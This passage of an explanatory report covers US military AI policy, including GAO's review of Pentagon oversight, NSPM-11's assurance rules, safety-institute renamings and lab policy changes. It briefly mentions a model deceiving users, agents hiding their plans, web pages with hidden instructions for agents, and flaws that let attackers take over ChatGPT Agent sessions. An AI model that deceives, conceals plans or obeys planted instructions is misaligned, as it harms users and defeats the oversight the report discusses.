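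CDAO officials said they had been too busy to organise meetings, partly because they were writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to a government-wide project on AI risks, so at least some of their time went to other safety work. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could stop again because it has no charter setting out its role or how often it meets.

These problems began before Hegseth's push for speed. The council stopped meeting while Joe Biden was still president, more than a year before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was already overdue with its AI policy and its plan for carrying out the department's adoption strategy. But Hegseth's strategy did change what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. According to GAO, it specified that Responsible AI uses models free from any usage policy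 that might limit lawful military applications. Officials who work on Responsible AI may now have to get a developer's restrictions removed.

### Ten projects

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Answer | Out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
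| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | 7 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The other three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously, as Martell had called for in 2023. The six projects with known risks may be a good sign, because a team that has found a risk can address it. The other four may have safer systems, or may not have looked hard for risks.

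Some of the gaps are also less alarming than they seem. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She also noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

GAO warned that it cannot tell from ten projects how common these gaps are across the department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials think the true number of AI projects is probably higher than 378. The survey also relied on respondents' descriptions of their own work. It ran from June to August 2025, about five months before Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show whether the strategy made oversight better or worse. GAO could find out by surveying the same ten teams again.

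The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, though it had had only eight days. A recommendation from 2023 was also still open in September 2025. GAO had asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and said it would need more money to finish the work, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

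### The office that tests weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because officials who buy a weapon have an interest in it passing its tests. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. The services run most of these tests. The office reviews their plans and results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its use of contractors. It had published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems only the previous December. Hegseth said the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services can still test their AI, but fewer people outside the buying organisation will check how they test it.

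Hegseth did not make the cuts because of AI, so they are weak evidence that an AI race drives out safety. But they do make the Pentagon less able to find problems in the models it is adopting so quickly. The cuts save less than 0.05 percent of the department's budget, so the Pentagon could easily afford more independent testing if it wanted to, though finding time for the tests under the 30-day rule would be harder.

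### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial and open-source technology, assurance, and accountability. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

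Under the assurance pillar, agencies must test their AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want much the same properties. A robust system keeps working outside the conditions its designers intended, and a controllable one lets people monitor and correct it.

But Trump also used "assurance" to mean that a system will be available when soldiers need it. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable demand from an army, but it could slow down safety repairs. A developer that found its model deceiving users would need the government's permission before replacing the version on a military network.

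The public text only partly supports Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the memorandum assigned no office or money to assurance. Trump gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and to submit standard methods of testing. So he said who should write the methods, but not which office must apply them to each new model.

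Trump told agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control and asked for plans for an AI test range, but the range depends on available funds. Only Congress can appropriate money, though he could have promised to ask it for a specific amount. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. The public text contains no such deadline, and they may have been thinking of Hegseth's January rule.

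Biden's memorandum gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, a central role in testing models before their release. Trump's memorandum gives no role to the institute's successor, and the commerce secretary is not among the 15 officials it is addressed to. The testing methods will therefore come from the agencies that want to use the models. Those agencies know best what the models must do in wartime, but they also have the most reason to want the models quickly.

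### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both governments said they wanted to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Britain also said its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would work more closely with the government's defence laboratory. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

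Because of these changes, researchers on fairness and discrimination lost much of the support they might have had from two governments. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models also take up staff time but do little to make any model safer.

Work on the risk of losing control of AI fared better, at least in Britain. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under human control. Its partners included governments and companies, among them Anthropic. The institute's tests of hacking ability serve safety as well as defence, because the ability to hack made the agents that broke into Hugging Face dangerous.

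Some of CAISI's security work has directly improved commercial products. In 2025 its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was also safety work, because an attacker who takes over an agent can make it do things that neither the developer nor the user wants.

Defence ministries did not make these decisions. Both governments wanted to attract AI companies and worry less about speech, and national security gave them a reason to keep testing models. Without that reason, the Trump administration might have closed the American institute, as many people expected in early 2025, instead of renaming it.

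### What the laboratories promised

AI companies have also dropped or weakened several of their restrictions. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. The policy still forbade people to use OpenAI's models to develop weapons or harm others, but the company said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure open-source software. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

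These changes gave the companies more customers but did not require them to do less safety research. A blanket ban was also crude, because it kept an army from using a model to translate a manual as well as to aim a missile. But Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and outsiders have to rely on many other voluntary promises from the same companies, including the testing in September's White House accord.

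In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and that the federal safety rules it had hoped for had not arrived. It now promises to publish its safety goals and regular risk reports.

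The new policy is close to the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic's reasoning also resembles Sherman's in 2023, although Sherman worried about China and Anthropic mostly about other developers. OpenAI had already reserved a similar right in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such policies are weak because each company can cite the others as a reason to continue. If no company is far enough ahead, none has to stop, however dangerous the models become.

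No public evidence shows that the Pentagon forced Anthropic to change its policy, although the new version took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. The company's stated reasons were about competitors and regulation. Hegseth was demanding fewer limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, not a change to when Anthropic would pause training, and Anthropic publicly refused him two days later. The comprehensive rewrite of the policy had probably also taken much longer than the final days of the dispute.

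### Safety research that armed forces pay for

Armed forces also pay for safety research, and did so long before ChatGPT. Besides its work on detecting fakes, DARPA announced a programme called Explainable AI in 2016. It paid researchers to build systems that could explain their decisions, and to test whether the explanations helped people. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but these improved their work only when the task was hard enough to need them, and sometimes gave people too much to think about. Explanations were especially helpful when the AI was wrong. This matters for automation bias because an analyst who can see why a model identified a cargo as it did is more likely to notice a mistake.

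In 2019 DARPA announced another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, to protect AI systems from inputs that an enemy has designed to fool them. A few stickers on a road sign can make an image-recognition program misread it, and a similar trick might hide a tank. Researchers in the programme wrote software for testing defences against such attacks and extended an existing set of tools from IBM. Anyone can download these tools, including companies that make medical scanners or self-driving cars.

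Most of this work concerned programs that classify images, so only part of it carries over to language models. Highlighting the pixels that led a program to label an image as a tank is very different from finding out whether an agent is hiding its plans. Language models also remain vulnerable to deceptive inputs, such as web pages with hidden instructions for an agent. DARPA's researchers therefore did not solve the general problem, but they paid attention to it when most commercial developers cared mainly about average accuracy.

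Governments can also help with tests that companies cannot run alone. A tester can't tell whether a chatbot gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon without knowing which advice is right, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads. The agency's specialists tested Claude in a secure setting and helped the company build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 percent accurate in early tests and offered to share the approach with other developers.

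Military customers also want predictable systems, such as drones that won't attack their own side, and this gives suppliers a commercial reason to build them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If buyers treat the two as the same, a safer model wins more contracts, and safety no longer slows a team down as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*.

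That argument is strongest for ordinary mistakes and weaker when safety means refusing to act. American engineers who designed nuclear weapons wanted a bomb to always explode when the president ordered it and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict because every lock that prevents an unauthorised launch could also fail during an authorised one. Many officers cared more that the weapons would work when ordered, and some resisted the coded locks that President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

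Military demands on AI show some of the same imbalance. Judge Katsas worried about models that refuse, and Hegseth wanted one without its developer's restrictions. A model that obeys every authorised user is predictable, but also very useful to an intruder who has stolen an officer's login. A military buyer will probably pay more readily for a model that makes fewer mistakes than for one that sometimes refuses requests.

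### What civilian developers can use

How much defence-funded safety work helps everyone else depends on what researchers may publish.

| Work | What civilians can use | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's robustness programme | Papers and free testing software | Weaknesses in particular military systems |
| Nuclear classifier | A filter in a commercial chatbot, and a method that other developers can copy | The weapons knowledge behind it |
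| Tests with Mythos on classified networks | Repairs to commercial software, if agencies report the flaws | Flaws in government systems, and any that agencies keep for spying |
| Daily use on classified networks | Very little | Requests, mistakes and corrections |

Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows that secret knowledge can benefit the public without being disclosed. But outside researchers cannot fully check the classifier because the right answers are secret, so the public has to trust Anthropic and the government when they say it works.

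The last row probably describes the most serious loss. Developers improve their models partly by studying how they fail, and soldiers and intelligence officers now use those models for some of their most difficult and dangerous work. But Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. If a model on a secret network misreads a ship's manifest, its developer may never find out, and the next version may make the same kind of mistake for a hospital or a bank.

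The Pentagon could pass on many of these lessons without revealing secrets. Its staff could rewrite a failed request with invented details, such as a delivery truck in place of the ship, check that the model still got it wrong, and send the harmless version to the developer. Airlines and regulators already learn from confidential reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes. A similar system for military AI would need people with both security clearances and technical skill. The Responsible AI Division would have been a natural place for them, but seven of its ten posts are empty.

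Safety tools are also hard to move from unclassified to classified systems. Bot Mutiny reports that, in GAO's survey, the Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force respondent said that suppliers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms. The military users who handle the most dangerous work may therefore lack tools that an office worker on an unclassified network already has, and may know too little about their models to test them well.
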